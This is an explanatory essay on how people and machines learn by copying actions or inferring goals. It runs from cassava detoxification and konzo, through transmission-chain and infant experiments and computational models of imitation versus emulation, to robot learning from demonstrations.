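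The mother in Henrich's example is hypothetical, but people have shortened cassava processing and been harmed by it. Banea, Poulter and Rosling, in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, found that women in a region affected by konzo, a disease that abruptly and permanently weakens or paralyzes the legs, soaked the roots for only one night when they were in a hurry to sell them. People in a neighboring unaffected region always soaked them for four nights. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* cites a finding that soaking for more than 72 hours removes 90 percent of the cyanide-producing compounds.

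These women cut the soaking short to earn money, not because they had reasoned that soaking does nothing. The harm also came faster than in Henrich's story. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) reports that the disease follows several weeks of a diet high in cyanide and low in protein, typically during a food shortage. Even so, people found the cause hard to identify. In the Congo they blamed sorcery or divine punishment, and a 1981 outbreak in Mozambique was at first attributed to a virus. Some of the damage may also go unnoticed. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* describes poorer cognitive performance among children in affected areas who don't have konzo. Those areas are also poor and short of food, so cyanide may not account for the whole difference.

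### When a step is worth copying

Henrich's argument doesn't imply that people should copy everything. A simple rule is to copy a step if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the step matters, L is the loss if it matters and is missing, and c is the cost of doing it.

Suppose a result is worth 100 units of effort and each step takes 1 unit. A learner should copy a step that has a 5 percent chance of being necessary, because leaving it out saves 1 unit but loses 5 on average. If the learner drops five such steps, each of which may be necessary independently of the others, the chance of success falls to 0.95^5, or about 77 percent. Dropping all five is therefore worth about 77 units on average, while copying them is worth 100 − 5 = 95. Each omission looks sensible by itself because each step is probably useless.

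Suppose success is worth 100 points and each step takes 1 point of effort. If a step has only a 0.1 percent chance of mattering, leaving it out loses 0.1 points on average, so it is better to skip it. Skipping five such steps leaves an average of 99.5 points, compared with 95 for copying them all. With these numbers, a step is worth copying if its chance of mattering is above 1 percent, and that threshold falls as the stakes rise. When the loss is paralysis, even a slight chance can justify a quarter of a day's work.

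The calculation changes if the learner can test a step by leaving it out. Omitting a step that has a 5 percent chance of being necessary loses 4 on average, the expected loss of 5 minus the 1 saved. But there is a 95 percent chance that the learner discovers the step is useless, which saves 1 on every later occasion. The test is worthwhile if the learner will repeat the task at least five more times. A person who opens the same box every day should experiment, as in the "copy all, refine later" strategy, while a person who will open it once should copy.

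This reasoning works only when failure is obvious. In the cassava case, the food tastes fine whether or not the missing step mattered, so the mother can't learn about the danger from her test. She takes the result as proof that the step is unnecessary, and goes on losing 5 to save 1 every time she cooks.

A step is more likely to matter if it belongs to a long tradition and people who left it out did badly and were rarely copied. But according to the University of Notre Dame's essay, this process favors practices that help people survive and reproduce, which aren't necessarily the most pleasant, truthful or efficient ones. An old step has probably been useful to someone, but perhaps not in a way that the present learner wants.

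Conditions may also have changed. Suppose a step has a 5 percent chance of mattering where it arose and can matter elsewhere only if conditions are the same. If there is a 10 percent chance that they are, the step has a 0.5 percent chance of mattering here and an expected value of 0.5, so the learner should drop it. Cassava is a real example. Cooks usually just boil the varieties that contain little cyanide, so a family that switched to one of these and kept up the full Tukanoan procedure would waste hours a day.

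A change can also make the old steps insufficient. Nzwalo and Cliff note that drought may raise the poison in the roots beyond what traditional processing can remove, so a family that copied its grandparents perfectly could still fall ill. Researchers have introduced an extra step, wetting the flour, in villages with a history of konzo. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30 to 40 percent of households adopted it in two villages in Mozambique, and fewer in a third, compared with 68 to 94 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The researchers attribute the gap to how often konzo occurs. It appears every year in the Congolese district, whereas the Mozambican villages see few or no new cases when rainfall is normal. The Mozambican households treated the step much as the rule would suggest for a wet year, but the next drought may arrive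 before they have the habit.

### Improvement without understanding

Henrich's argument is part of a wider dispute about how people came to have such good technologies. On the "cognitive niche" hypothesis, people invent and pass on tools because they understand causes. On the "cultural niche" hypothesis, each generation keeps whatever happens to work a little better, so a tool can become excellent without anyone understanding why it works.

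Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the second idea in 2019 with a transmission chain, an experiment in which each participant learns from the previous one. Participants slid four weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. Each of the 14 chains had five French students, and each student had five tries. Every student after the first saw their predecessor's last two arrangements and the speeds they reached. Students were paid for both their own speed and their successor's.

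The average speed on a student's last try rose from 124 meters an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would reach about 154. After their tries, the students saw pairs of wheels and predicted which would be faster. Their average score barely changed, from 4.6 points to 4.5, though the data can't rule out a gain of up to a quarter of a point per generation.

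In 14 more chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and they narrowed what people tried. For example, students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights near the center mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood that principle better than students without a theory, but they understood less well that an off-center weight can give the wheel a faster start. An explanation can limit exploration much as a teacher's demonstration did for the children with the musical toy.

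Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* quotes Morin's reply that an imperfect understanding of technology is still an understanding. He points out that the students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in every way, and Derex and colleagues agree that good intuitions probably sped up the improvement. It is also unclear whether the chains did better than one persistent student would have, because nobody worked alone for all 25 tries. The students learned each wheel's speed immediately, while the mother in Henrich's example had no such feedback, so the experiment is a better test of improvement by trial and selection than of faith in inherited steps.

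*Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (Arizona State University, 2021) describes a study of bow making among the Hadza of Tanzania, who depend on their bows. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps, asking, for instance, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the string sat farther from the bow. The makers understood some of the trade-offs in a bow's design but not others, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no individuals stood out as experts in how bows work.

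The Hadza bow is nonetheless an excellent weapon, so a maker doesn't need a full causal understanding to build one. The interviews are weaker evidence of how the design arose, because the people who first improved it may have understood things that their descendants no longer need to know. Some makers may also know how to adjust a bow without being able to answer a question about it. Harris doesn't think the two hypotheses exclude each other, since the makers did understand some important features.

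### Seeing the action or only the result

Neither study tested whether cumulative improvement requires people to copy movements. The students in the wheel study copied arrangements of weights, which are results, and never watched one another work. Whether copying movements is necessary matters for the claim that apes lack complex technology because they copy actions poorly.

Caldwell and Millen (2009), in *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, had people build paper planes. According to Cognition and Culture's *Is Imitation Necessary?*, 700 people took part in 70 small groups, and the researchers varied whether participants could see others' actions, see the finished planes or receive teaching. Any one of these sources was enough for the planes to improve. In a similar experiment, people made baskets to carry rice. Those who could only examine earlier baskets improved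 as much as those who had watched or been taught, although teaching led to sturdier baskets.

Paper planes, however, are an easy case for result emulation, because most adults have folded one before and can unfold or inspect a finished plane to see how it was made. Wasielewski (2014), in *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, asked groups to build weight-bearing devices from reed and clay. She compared three kinds of social learning with learning alone, and her results favored imitation. The contrast with paper planes makes sense, because clay can hide how the reeds inside it fit together. But it rests on very few experiments, and the materials differed in familiarity as well as in how much they concealed.

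### Emulation guided by relevance

Henrich's argument requires learners to keep the steps of a procedure, but not to reproduce the demonstrator's movements. A daughter who lifts the cassava with a different grip and lets it stand for two days in a different pot gets the same protection. This distinction is central to Gergely and Király's *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation*, which argues that people have no special mechanism for copying opaque actions. It proposes that a learner instead stores the main goal and any subgoals the demonstrator marks as relevant, then reaches each by any available means.

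Their evidence comes from 14-month-olds and the head-touch lamp. In a 2012 study with Chen, the demonstrator leaned down to a lamp fixed to the table, but the infants got one they could pick up. Fifty-eight percent lifted it to their heads, which nobody had shown them, so they too seem to have emulated the subgoal of bringing head and lamp together.

Gergely and Király also revised two of the conditions that Paulus and colleagues had used against rational imitation. In one, the demonstrator held out her hands toward the lamp, palms up, and kept them in the air while she touched it with her head. The 12 infants she addressed copied the head touch more often than the 12 she didn't (p = 0.05). In the other, she rested her hands on two balls. More infants copied her when the balls sat on plates, so that she could have let go, than when they rolled away as soon as she let go (p = 0.054). Her hands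 were on the table in both ball versions, so motor resonance predicts no difference between them. Both findings need repeating, because the groups had only 12 to 14 infants and the results were on the edge of significance.

When a demonstrator lit a lamp with her hand as well as her head, only one infant lit it with the head. Gergely and Király reason that infants who know two accepted methods feel free to choose the easier one, whereas a blind copier would have used both.

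On this account, variation is useful because learners who reach a subgoal in their own way sometimes find a better way, while an exact copy can improve on the original only by accident. One difficulty is that useless-looking steps should then disappear as people discover shortcuts. Gergely and Király reply that adults demonstrate these steps again from time to time, which reminds learners that the longer way is deliberate. The waiting step in cassava preparation would survive because mothers keep pointing it out, without anybody copying blindly.

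But a girl who watches her mother work in silence gets no such signal, so on this theory she should be more willing to skip the wait. The lower rate of copying among the infants whom the demonstrator didn't address fits that prediction, but they had seen an odd way to light a lamp, not a step in a long procedure that they would repeat for years. The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a broader doubt in a comment on the draft. He wrote that people mostly learn techniques in later childhood or as adults, when they may learn in ways that infants don't. The infant studies also follow a technique through only one learner, so they can't show that it would survive a chain of people who each copy it loosely.

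### Conditions that favor each strategy

A learner chooses partly between copying steps and working out the goal, and partly between copying movements and copying results. The experiments mainly test the choice between movements and results. The case for keeping steps whose benefits are invisible still rests largely on argument.

| Condition | Strategy it favors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a missing step is severe and slow to appear | Copy every step | Argument, with observational evidence from cassava |
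| The learner will do the task only once and the steps are cheap | Copy every step | Argument from the decision rule |
| Failure is immediate and cheap, and the task recurs | Copy first, then test omissions | Argument; the wheel experiment shows that quick feedback allows improvement |
| The finished object reveals how to make it | Work from the result | Experiments with paper planes and baskets |
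| The materials are unfamiliar and the object hides its construction | Copy the actions | One experiment with reed and clay |
| Conditions differ from those in which the method arose | Work out what each step is for | Argument, with observational evidence from droughts |
| A demonstrator marks a subgoal as relevant | Keep the subgoal, choose the movements | Small experiments with infants; argument for its role in culture |

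One procedure can call for more than one of these strategies. A cassava cook might safely replace her grater with a machine, because she can see whether the roots are well grated. But she shouldn't shorten the soaking unless someone can measure the cyanide left in the roots.

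## How adults switch between copying choices and inferring goals

Most experiments with children and animals record only a few responses from each learner, so they can't show whether the same individual copies at some times and infers the goal at others. Adults will complete hundreds of trials, so researchers can write each strategy as a learning rule and test which rule, or which mixture of the two, best predicts a person's choices.

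In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) studied how adults switch between copying choices and inferring goals by scanning the brains of two groups of 30 adults as they played a game. The researchers used the second group to test the findings from the first, and registered their analysis before collecting the second group's data.

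### Slot machines with a hidden prize

Participants saw three slot machines that gave out green, red and blue tokens. At any moment one color was worth 10 cents and the other two were worth nothing, and the valuable color changed without warning. Each machine displayed its chances of producing each color. On two-thirds of the trials, participants watched a video of a demonstrator choosing a machine. On the rest they chose for themselves. They knew that the demonstrator always knew the valuable color and chose correctly, but nobody told them which color it was. They therefore couldn't learn by noticing which choices had paid off. (Some neuroscientists use "emulation" for exactly that kind of learning, as *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* does.)

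On every trial one machine was out of use, and this is what separates the two strategies. Suppose the machines have these chances:

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

The demonstrator picks A over B, then C over B, then A over B again. The participant must then choose between A and C. A copier picks A, the demonstrator's most frequent and most recent choice. But picking A over B rules out red, and picking C over B rules out green, so a participant who works out that the valuable color must be blue picks C.

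### Two rules and a weight

The copying rule gives each machine a value, which starts at 0. After each of the demonstrator's choices, the values of the chosen and rejected machines change:

chosen machine: new value = old value + α × (1 − old value)

rejected machine: new value = old value + α × (−1 − old value)

The learning rate α sets how much one observation counts. If α is 0.5, A ends the example at 0.75 and C at 0.5, so the copier prefers A.

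The inference rule is a simple form of inverse planning. Each color starts with a probability of one-third, and Bayes' rule updates it after each observation, using this prior:

prior = λ × old probability + (1 − λ) × average probability of the other two colors

The likelihood is 1 if someone seeking that color would have made the demonstrator's choice, and 0 if not. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.99, which leaves a small chance that the valuable color has just changed. A machine's value is its chance of producing each color multiplied by the probability that the color is valuable, summed over the three colors. In the example, the probability that blue is the valuable color ends at about 0.995, so C is worth about 0.75 and A about 0.20.

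A softmax rule then turns each set of values into a probability of choosing each machine, and the model combines the two results:

P(choice) = ω × P(choice by inference) + (1 − ω) × P(choice by copying)

ω = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reliability of inference − reliability of copying + δ)))

Inference is reliable when the inferred values clearly favor one machine, and copying is reliable when the demonstrator's choice matches the copying rule's prediction. Both reliabilities run from 0 to 1. The parameter δ is a person's standing bias toward one strategy. Without this bias, the weight ω can range only from about 0.27 to 0.73, so a person in the model always uses some of each strategy.

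To compare the models, the researchers estimated each model's settings from 24 people and predicted the choices of the other six. They repeated this until they had predictions for everyone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Choices predicted, first group | Choices predicted, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Copying only | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Both, with the weight above | 76.5% | 74.9% |
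| Inference, plus repeating the latest choice | 76.5% | 76.2% |

Models that mixed copying and inference did best in both groups. Copying alone predicted more choices than inference alone, but inference alone did better on a second measure of fit, so it is unclear from these results which strategy matters more.

### What shifted people toward each strategy

The valuable color changed once in some blocks of 30 trials and five times in others. The researchers also varied how sharply the machines differed. Each machine's chances were 75, 20 and 5 percent in the clear version and 50, 30 and 20 percent in the ambiguous version.

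The average weight on inference was 0.60 when the machines were clear and the color changed often, and 0.47 when the machines were ambiguous and the color rarely changed. In the second group, the averages were 0.55 and 0.43. Part of this shift is expected because the formula for the weight depends on both conditions. Fitting each rule alone in each condition gives a more independent check. With clear machines, inference fitted most participants better, however often the color changed. With ambiguous machines, copying fitted most participants better when the color rarely changed, and neither rule had an advantage when it changed often. The second group showed the same pattern.

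### Signals in the brain

The scanner measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls with brain activity. Signals related to the copying rule appeared in the first group but not reliably in the second. Charpentier and colleagues therefore tried a simpler model, shown in the last row of the table. In this model, people infer the valuable color when they can do it reliably. Otherwise, they choose whichever of the machines now in use the demonstrator chose most recently.

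In this model, the reliability of inference correlated with activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the side of the frontal lobe, in both groups (p = 0.004 in each). It also correlated with activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to thinking about people's minds (p = 0.04 and p = 0.02). These tests were one-sided, and the p = 0.04 result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

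Each strategy also had its own brain signal while participants watched the demonstrator choose. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose with how much the choice changed the probabilities of the colors. Motor and parietal areas responded when the demonstrator switched machines. People may therefore keep both strategies up to date and decide between them later. But the researchers revised the model after seeing both groups' data, and a scan can't show that any of these regions controls the decision.

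### Raising the stakes

In 2025, Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman tested 226 adults on a fishing-game version of the task, with boats in place of machines and fish in place of tokens (*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*). The simpler model, a mixture of inference and repeating the latest choice, again fitted best, with a weight of about 0.64 on inference.

Levy and colleagues tested whether people choose a strategy by weighing its mental effort against its payoff. In half of the blocks, presented as festival days, a valuable fish earned ten times as much. In simulations of this game, inference caught more fish than copying, so higher stakes should have led people to infer more. Severe stakes favored copying in the cassava example, where the cook couldn't see what a step did, but these participants knew what each boat was likely to catch.

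The stakes had no detectable effect on the weight participants gave to inference, which was 0.64 in low-stakes blocks and 0.63 in high-stakes blocks. Each block also opened with a sequence much like the example with machines A, B and C, after which copying and inference favored different boats. Participants chose the boat that inference favored 62 percent of the time on average, with no reliable difference between festival days and ordinary ones.

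Levy and colleagues think it most likely that inferring the demonstrator's goal was too easy here for effort to matter. The total bonus, at most $3.50, may also have been too small. They also note that apes often emulate while close copying is more typical of humans, which makes it doubtful that emulation is always the more demanding strategy.

Group averages also hide differences between people. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (*Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, 2024) gave 126 and then 493 adults a task in which they could learn from a demonstrator or from their own winnings. Many participants shifted toward whichever source was less uncertain. Others kept a fixed mixture, relied on one source throughout, or didn't learn. A separate study of copying and inference, *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning*, reports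 that people with more autistic traits had a weaker bias toward inferring goals.

### Taking a policy, a value or a goal

Copying a choice and inferring a goal are only two of the ways a person might learn from someone else. In *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (2022), Charley Wu, Natalia Vélez and Fiery Cushman propose that the strength of human social learning lies in switching between several kinds of computation and combining their results. In *Representational exchange in social learning*, Vélez, Wu and Cushman describe choosing between computations as a trade-off between how demanding each one is and how flexibly the learner can use its result.

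A new employee notices that a colleague buys lunch at the same café every day. She could copy his policy, meaning what he does in each situation, and go there too. This takes almost no thought, but it doesn't help when the café is closed. She could instead learn how much he values each place nearby, which would give her a second choice. If she works out his goal, say a cheap lunch within ten minutes, she can judge a new café he has never visited. She may also pick up a belief from him, such as that the sandwich shop is always slow on Fridays, which would be useful even if she doesn't share his goal.

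Inferring a goal allows more flexibility than copying a choice, but it takes more work. The observer has to consider what else the other person could have done, then plan her own actions. This could explain why someone who cares only about the result might still copy closely, since copying saves the effort of understanding. A first test of this reasoning, using a fishing game, did not support the claim that people infer more when inference is more beneficial, though tests with harder tasks might.

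### Whom to copy when people want different things

In the slot-machine game, the participant and the demonstrator both want the valuable token. Outside the laboratory, a learner may correctly infer what someone wants and conclude that she shouldn't copy him.

Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested whether people copy those who share their preferences. They had 150 adults move around a grid collecting colored gems, which were worth different points to different players. Participants first watched two simulated players, only one of whom had the same point values as they did. When the researchers then hid the gems, so that participants could see only which way each player had gone, 63 of 72 participants followed the player with matching preferences. When the gems were visible again but new and of unknown value, 50 and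 then 55 of the 72 still followed that player. They seem to have assumed that someone who had shared their preferences before would do so again.

The other 78 participants also watched two new players, one of whom chose the same gems as the player with matching preferences. When only the new players remained, 52 of the 78 followed that player's match on the first level. On the second level 41 did, close to chance, perhaps because some were curious about the gem they had passed up. In all, 53 participants said they had chosen at random, and only 16 of these 78 described the reasoning that the experiment was testing. Some may also have thought that one player was better at the game, although they were told that the players were equally capable.

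These participants inferred preferences to decide whose choices to copy, so the two strategies can work together. But tracking many people's preferences would take a lot of memory. *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023) models a learner who tries to do well while storing as little as possible about others. Sorting people into a few types would be one way to store less.

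### Copying when the evidence is hard to read

Copying can help even when it adds no information. In *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight tried to guess whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, everyone guessed and then saw a ball drawn at random. In one version, people could see every ball the group had drawn. In another, they could also see one another's earlier guesses. A perfect reasoner would have ignored those guesses, because they were based on balls that everybody could see.

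People nevertheless picked the better-supported color more often when they could see other people's guesses. They relied on those guesses almost only when the numbers of red and green balls were close. A game produces up to 160 draws, and a close count is easy to get wrong even with a table of past draws on the screen, so the guesses may have worked as a check. The benefit depends on people copying only some of the time, because if everyone always copied, the balls would not influence the guesses.

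The experiment had 606 participants across all its versions. People who could see the balls but not the guesses took part online, and half of the sessions showing both were held in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found that people who saw both behaved much the same online and in the laboratory. Others' guesses also helped people who could see only their own balls, though in that case groups of eight did no better than groups of four.

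In both the urn and the slot-machine experiments, people relied on others' choices when the evidence in front of them was hard to interpret.

### From choosing to doing

People in these experiments copied choices, not movements. The published version of the slot-machine study, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020), accordingly replaced the preprint's term "action imitation" with "choice imitation." Participants saw a video of the demonstrator pressing a button, but they already knew how to press one, and how the demonstrator pressed it made no difference. Other tasks don't show the movement at all. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* notes that its participants never saw the demonstrator's movements, and leaves open whether seeing them would change the results.

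Learning a skill is different because the learner can know the goal from the start and still not know how to achieve it, as when someone learning to serve in tennis doesn't know how to swing the racket. In *Observational learning of atypical biological kinematics in autism*, Foster, Bennett and colleagues (2023) treat observing and imitating how a demonstrator moves as the basis for acquiring new motor skills. Here copying may be harder than inferring the goal, because the goal is obvious and matching the movement takes months. A weight of 0.64 on inference in a fishing game is therefore weak evidence of how much an apprentice potter copies.

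Participants in these games also face less uncertainty than learners outside the laboratory. The machines display their chances, the demonstrator never makes a mistake, and no choice includes a step that might be useless. A learner at a puzzle box has to judge both the demonstrator's competence and how the box works, and a mistake about one can lead to a mistake about the other. Researchers could bring the two kinds of experiment closer by having adults watch someone use an unfamiliar tool over many trials, with the goal and the best grip each changing from time to time. Fitting both rules to what people did with their hands would show whether they switch between copying and inference there too.

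## What this suggests for machines that learn from demonstrations

Engineers can train a robot to copy a demonstrator's actions, or to infer the demonstrator's goal and find its own way to reach it. The choice is much like the child's at the puzzle box. The psychologists' terms describe these two kinds of training fairly well, but they fit imperfectly in places, which affects which findings carry over.

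### Matching the terms

A policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. In behavioral cloning, engineers record demonstrations as pairs of situations and actions, then adjust the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

choose the policy with the largest total of log P(demonstrated action | situation)

The objective in behavioral cloning doesn't refer to a goal, so the method is the machine counterpart of action copying. Inverse reinforcement learning is the counterpart of goal emulation. It infers a reward that would make the demonstrator's behavior a sensible plan, often using a softmax likelihood like the one in models of human observers, and the robot then plans for that reward. A robot can also learn from outcomes alone, such as photographs of a correctly laid table, which corresponds to result emulation.

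Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, use the floating peanut task to connect animal social learning with machine learning from demonstrations. If an ape can now reach water only by climbing, copying another ape's walk to the water will fail, but an ape that has learned that water raises the peanut can climb to get it. They warn that a machine can match an expert's actions by exploiting accidental patterns in the recordings, without learning what prompted the expert to act.

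The comparison between children and robots is weakest when it comes to the body. A child who copies an action has to solve the correspondence problem, which means working out which movements of their own body match the ones they saw. Behavioral cloning often avoids this problem because a person steers the robot's own arm with a joystick or virtual-reality headset while sensors record the position of each joint. This is like teaching a child to open the box by moving the child's hands. A robot that learns from video of a person still has to solve this matching problem.

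A cloned policy also has none of the motives that psychologists attribute to children, such as wanting to be like the adult or believing that tapping is the proper way to do the task. It taps the lid because the recordings include taps. Strictly, it does not overimitate either, since overimitation requires a learner that could see the step was unnecessary. Adults shift between copying actions and inferring goals depending on which seems more reliable, but engineers make that choice for a cloned policy when they pick its training data and method.

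If 50 of 100 demonstrations include a tap on the lid, and the sticker comes out in all 100, the policy that best fits those recordings taps about half the time, because the demonstrators did. A learner whose only goal was to get the sticker would stop tapping. The children Buchsbaum tested fell between these two cases, since only some left out an opening action that varied between successes.

Inverse reinforcement learning also differs from goal emulation. Engineers usually specify what the reward may depend on, such as distance or the position of a cup, but nobody gives an infant such a list. The machine normally adopts the reward it infers, while a person can understand what someone wants without wanting it too.

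### Four changes to the puzzle box

Suppose an adult shows two robots how to get a sticker out of a box by tapping the lid twice with a stick and sliding a door. One robot uses a policy cloned from 20 such demonstrations, all with the box in the same place. The other infers that the adult wants the sticker and plans with a model of the box and of its own arm.

Someone then moves the box 10 centimeters to the right. If the door handle is 3 centimeters wide, a policy that reproduces the recorded path misses it. A policy that uses a camera might correct for the move, but only if the demonstrations included boxes in different places, so that it could learn how the image relates to where the hand should go. The goal-inferring robot measures the new position and plans a new path.

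Suppose the robots have a suction cup where the adult has fingers. The copying robot can't use the recorded finger positions, because a suction cup can't pinch the handle as the adult did. The robot that infers her goal can push the door with the side of its cup, but it also has to allow for the different hand when it makes that inference. If the adult used the stick only because her fingers were too thick for a slot, a robot that judged her by what its own slim arm could do would conclude that she likes using sticks.

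In a third version of the box, the taps release a catch inside the lid. This is a case of causal opacity, and it favors the copier, which taps and opens the box even though it has no information about the catch. The goal-inferring robot's model of the box has no catch, so it leaves out the taps and the door sticks. It could recover by adding the taps after it fails, or by treating them as evidence that the adult knew something about the box.

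Finally, the inferred goal may be slightly wrong. If the box held one sticker in every demonstration, "take a sticker" and "empty the box" fit the demonstrations equally well. A robot that infers "empty the box" will take all ten stickers from a box that holds ten. Better planning makes this worse, since a better planner will also find the sticker caught under the flap. The cloned policy takes one sticker and stops, if the fuller box looks enough like the demonstration boxes.

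| Change | Copier | Goal-inferrer | What would help the one that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box moves | Fails if it learned from one position | Succeeds | Demonstrations with the box in many places |
| The learner has a different hand | Fails without a way to translate the movements | Succeeds if it can plan with its own hand | Copying the door's movement instead of the fingers' |
| A hidden catch makes the taps necessary | Succeeds | Fails at first | Keeping unexplained steps until a test shows they do nothing |
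| The inferred goal is slightly wrong | Unaffected while the scene looks familiar | Pursues the wrong goal efficiently | Demonstrations in which the possible goals lead to different actions |

Inferring the goal helps when the surroundings change in ways the robot can measure, while copying helps when the robot has incomplete information about the box or what the adult wants. A real task can involve both conditions, so a robot may do best to keep a step it can't explain but replan how to carry it out, much as a cassava cook can change her grater but not her soaking time.

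### When the robot's scene differs from the demonstration

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well robots perform a task when their own scene differs from the one in a human demonstration. The robot received a video of a person doing the task and then had to do it with the objects in front of it. The researchers defined four levels of mismatch and did not tell the robot which level it faced.

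They assembled more than 20,000 paired human and robot episodes covering over 50 tasks, such as stirring soup, folding towels and filing documents. They trained nine existing systems on these episodes. Four received a written description of the video, two learned a set of skills common to human and robot videos, and three received an encoded version of the video itself. Combining the last three with different video encoders gave 15 versions, all of which ran in simulation. Four also ran on a real two-armed robot, where volunteers judged the attempts without knowing the system or the level.

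The test used five tasks from the training set and five new ones. The researchers tried the systems on the new tasks both without further training and after ten robot demonstrations of each task. The table gives the average success of the four systems on the real robot.

| Level | What differs from the video | Example | Practiced tasks | New tasks, after ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
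| 0 | Nothing important | Same teapot and cup, same places | 54% | 42% |
| 1 | The layout | The cup is on the other side of the table | 55% | 42% |
| 2 | The objects, but not their kind | A glass teapot and a mug with a handle | 54% | 39% |
| 3 | The kind of object | A water tap in place of the teapot | 39% | 29% |

On average, success hardly changes until the robot has to use a different kind of object for the same purpose, which Zhou and colleagues call the decisive barrier to imitating intent. The size of this drop varies widely between systems, though. On the new tasks, XSkill fell from 56 percent at level 2 to 29 percent at level 3, while the other three systems together fell only from about 33 to 29 percent. On the practiced tasks, XSkill lost only 6 points, while the others fell from about 51 to 33 percent. Each task had only one substitution at each level, so the drop depends on ten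 particular swaps.

The simulations did not show the same barrier, with average success on practiced tasks of 62 percent at level 0, 48 percent at level 2 and 63 percent at level 3. Zhou and colleagues explain that they had also switched which arm did the work at level 2, and that a simulated object with a different function often responds to much the same motions as the original. They trust the real-robot results more on this point because real objects differ in weight, shape and grip.

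The systems did much worse on new tasks without further training. In simulation, no version succeeded more than 13 percent of the time, even though the new tasks were simpler than the practiced ones. Success rates were somewhat higher on the real robot. As the number of training tasks rose from 15 to 45, XSkill improved from 24 to 33 percent, and two other systems that used the video improved by 6 and 8 points. The one system that relied on a written description stayed at about 4 percent. In this condition, level 3 was no harder than level 0, with success rates of about 22 percent at level 3 and 21 percent at level 0, perhaps because the rate was already so low at level 0.

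A robot may score low even if it read the task correctly. Zhou and colleagues report many failures in which the gripper closed too early, stopped short of the object or didn't let go. A child who knows what an adult was trying to do can fumble in similar ways.

A robot might also succeed without using the video, because the objects on the table often show what the task is. To check this, the researchers swapped in a video of an unrelated task and left the robot's simulated scene unchanged. The success rate of one system, ACT, fell from 81 percent to 30 percent, and that of another, Diffusion Policy, fell from 67 percent to zero. So both systems used the video, but ACT could often succeed without it. The robot might still have used the video only to identify which of its practiced tasks to perform.

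Zhou and colleagues associate their four levels with terms from developmental psychology, starting with mimicry at level 0, followed by emulation, goal-directed imitation and analogy. They say the terms are only labels and don't describe what happens inside a robot. The levels describe how the scene changes, so a policy trained on many layouts could pass level 1 without representing any end state.

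Even success at level 0 doesn't show that a robot copied the person's movements, because nobody measured how closely its path matched theirs. A two-action test could check for copying, for example with videos of a person pressing the same button with either a fingertip or a knuckle.

### Inferring the intent as a program

All nine systems in the Imitator Game learned by matching recorded robot actions, so the results can't show whether a robot that explicitly inferred goals would do better. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a robot system that explicitly infers goals from one to three demonstrations.

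The system first turns camera images into a list of objects with their shapes and positions. A vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text, then suggests goals the demonstrator might have had and writes each as a short program. One program might put the utensils in the pot upright and in order of size. Given a new scene, the program picks out the utensils, sorts them, and passes the goals and constraints to a planner, which works out the movements.

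The system chooses between programs by inverse planning. The planner checks that the demonstration satisfies a program, then looks for other plans that would also have satisfied it. A program scores well if the demonstrator's plan was a sensible choice among these. The vision-language model receives the scores and revises its suggestions over several rounds.

The planner can't examine every possible movement, so it samples many ways of carrying out each plan and combines them into a single cost:

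robust cost = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × cost), with failed attempts counted as 0)

As in softmax, β sets how much extra weight lower costs get. Suppose β is 1. If half of the sampled attempts at one plan succeed, each at a cost of 2, its robust cost is about 2.7. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds at another plan, at a cost of 1, its robust cost is about 5.6. The system assumes that a person would favor the first plan because it is easier to carry out, even though the second has a lower cost when it succeeds.

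The system also has to decide whether the manner of an action was part of the goal. If someone keeps a mug upright while moving it to a coaster, the goal might be only to get the mug onto the coaster. The planner therefore estimates how often efficient movements to the coaster would keep the mug upright by chance. If that happens 5 percent of the time, one upright demonstration is 20 times as likely when staying upright was part of the goal. A system that initially gave this goal a probability of 0.05 would raise it to about 0.51 after one upright demonstration and to more than 0.99 after three.

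This is the reasoning in the lamp example, and it also applies to useless steps. Zandonati and colleagues point out that a detour is evidence of an intended subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better. By that logic, two taps that have no effect on a puzzle box are good evidence that the demonstrator wanted to tap. If the planner could represent tapping, the robot would probably copy the taps. Goal inference can therefore produce something like overimitation as well as prevent it.

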